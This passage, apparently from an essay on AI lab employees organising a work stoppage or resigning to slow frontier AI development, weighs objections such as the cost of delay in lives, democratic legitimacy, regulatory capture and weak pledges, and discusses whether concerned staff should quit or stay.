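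The value of a staff stoppage depends partly on how long a slowdown has to last. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, thinks it would take many years to make the risks very small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that the American lead over China is far too short for that, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He favours pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the US is serious. On this view, a few weeks' delay is almost worthless in itself, and a staff stoppage is worthwhile only if it brings such an agreement closer.

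### Objections

Some critics worry that the most careful people would leave the work to the least careful. This is a serious problem during a stoppage, because the staff still training models would be those who saw least reason to stop. It matters less if safety staff keep working and everyone returns after three months. The objection also assumes that careful people make a model safer by helping to build it, which is more plausible for someone who decides how to train a model than for someone who makes the chips run faster. Mowshowitz raises a similar doubt about Anthropic, which he thinks is encouraging other companies to race by racing itself.

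Employees also weren't elected to decide for the public, and a dozen of them with rare skills could hold up a technology that millions of people want. The usual reply is that executives weren't elected either, and that refusing to do a job is different from forbidding others to do it. This reply works well for a temporary stoppage meant to let legislators decide, but poorly for one that staff intend to continue until they get the policy they prefer.

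Staff who gained more power over a lab might not use it to slow development. Lotz writes that some Anthropic employees have come to believe that humanity will safely hand over authority to superintelligent systems instead of fighting to keep it. Amodei, by contrast, has rejected the idea that people should surrender free will to AI.

Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, criticised Amodei's proposed law, saying that rules written for rich labs let those labs "close the club behind them", Freedom Bunker reported. He may be right about the law, since large companies can afford the lawyers and auditors that such rules require. A staff stoppage, by contrast, would delay the leading labs and give smaller competitors a chance to catch up. His objection would still apply if the stoppage led to a law that the leading labs had drafted.

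A pledge with few signers would make staff look weak, and managers might take their complaints less seriously afterwards. Organisers can reduce this risk by polling people first and keeping early totals secret. But if a campaign fails this winter and AI takes over much of the research in 2027, organisers may not get a second attempt, even with better software.

Finally, delay postpones whatever good AI would do. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that his father died of a disease that was cured only a few years later. About 60 million people die each year, or 5 million a month. If AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, a month's delay could lead to about 500,000 more deaths. In a world of 8 billion people, raising the risk of extinction by about 0.006 percentage points would add the same number of expected deaths, so a month's delay would be worth it, even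 counting only people alive today, if it lowered that risk by more than this amount.

That is a very low bar for anyone who puts the risk above 10 percent, as Hubinger does. But a delay lowers the risk only if researchers use the extra month to make models safer or governments use it to reach an agreement. If the same people then build the same model in the same way, the delay will have led to deaths without reducing the risk.

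### Quit or stay?

Employees who want to slow their company down disagree about whether to keep working there. Alexander is in touch with organisers on both sides, and Wiblin supports both objecting from inside and quitting publicly.

A researcher who quits is certain to stop contributing to work she thinks is dangerous, and she doesn't have to wait for anyone else. Quitting also lets her speak more freely, as Jacob Coxon did, and warns other recruits, but she can do it only once.

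Staying makes sense for someone who has real influence and uses it. She can watch whether her company keeps its 14-day rule, argue with its lobbyists, or join a stoppage. But she risks continuing to build more capable models while she waits for a better moment to object. She could guard against this by deciding in advance what would make her leave and telling a friend outside the company.

Each resignation also makes a pledge's trigger harder to reach, because the pledge counts only current employees. If the ten most worried people on a team resign one by one over a year, the colleagues who would have joined them in a stoppage may never find out how close they were to having enough people.
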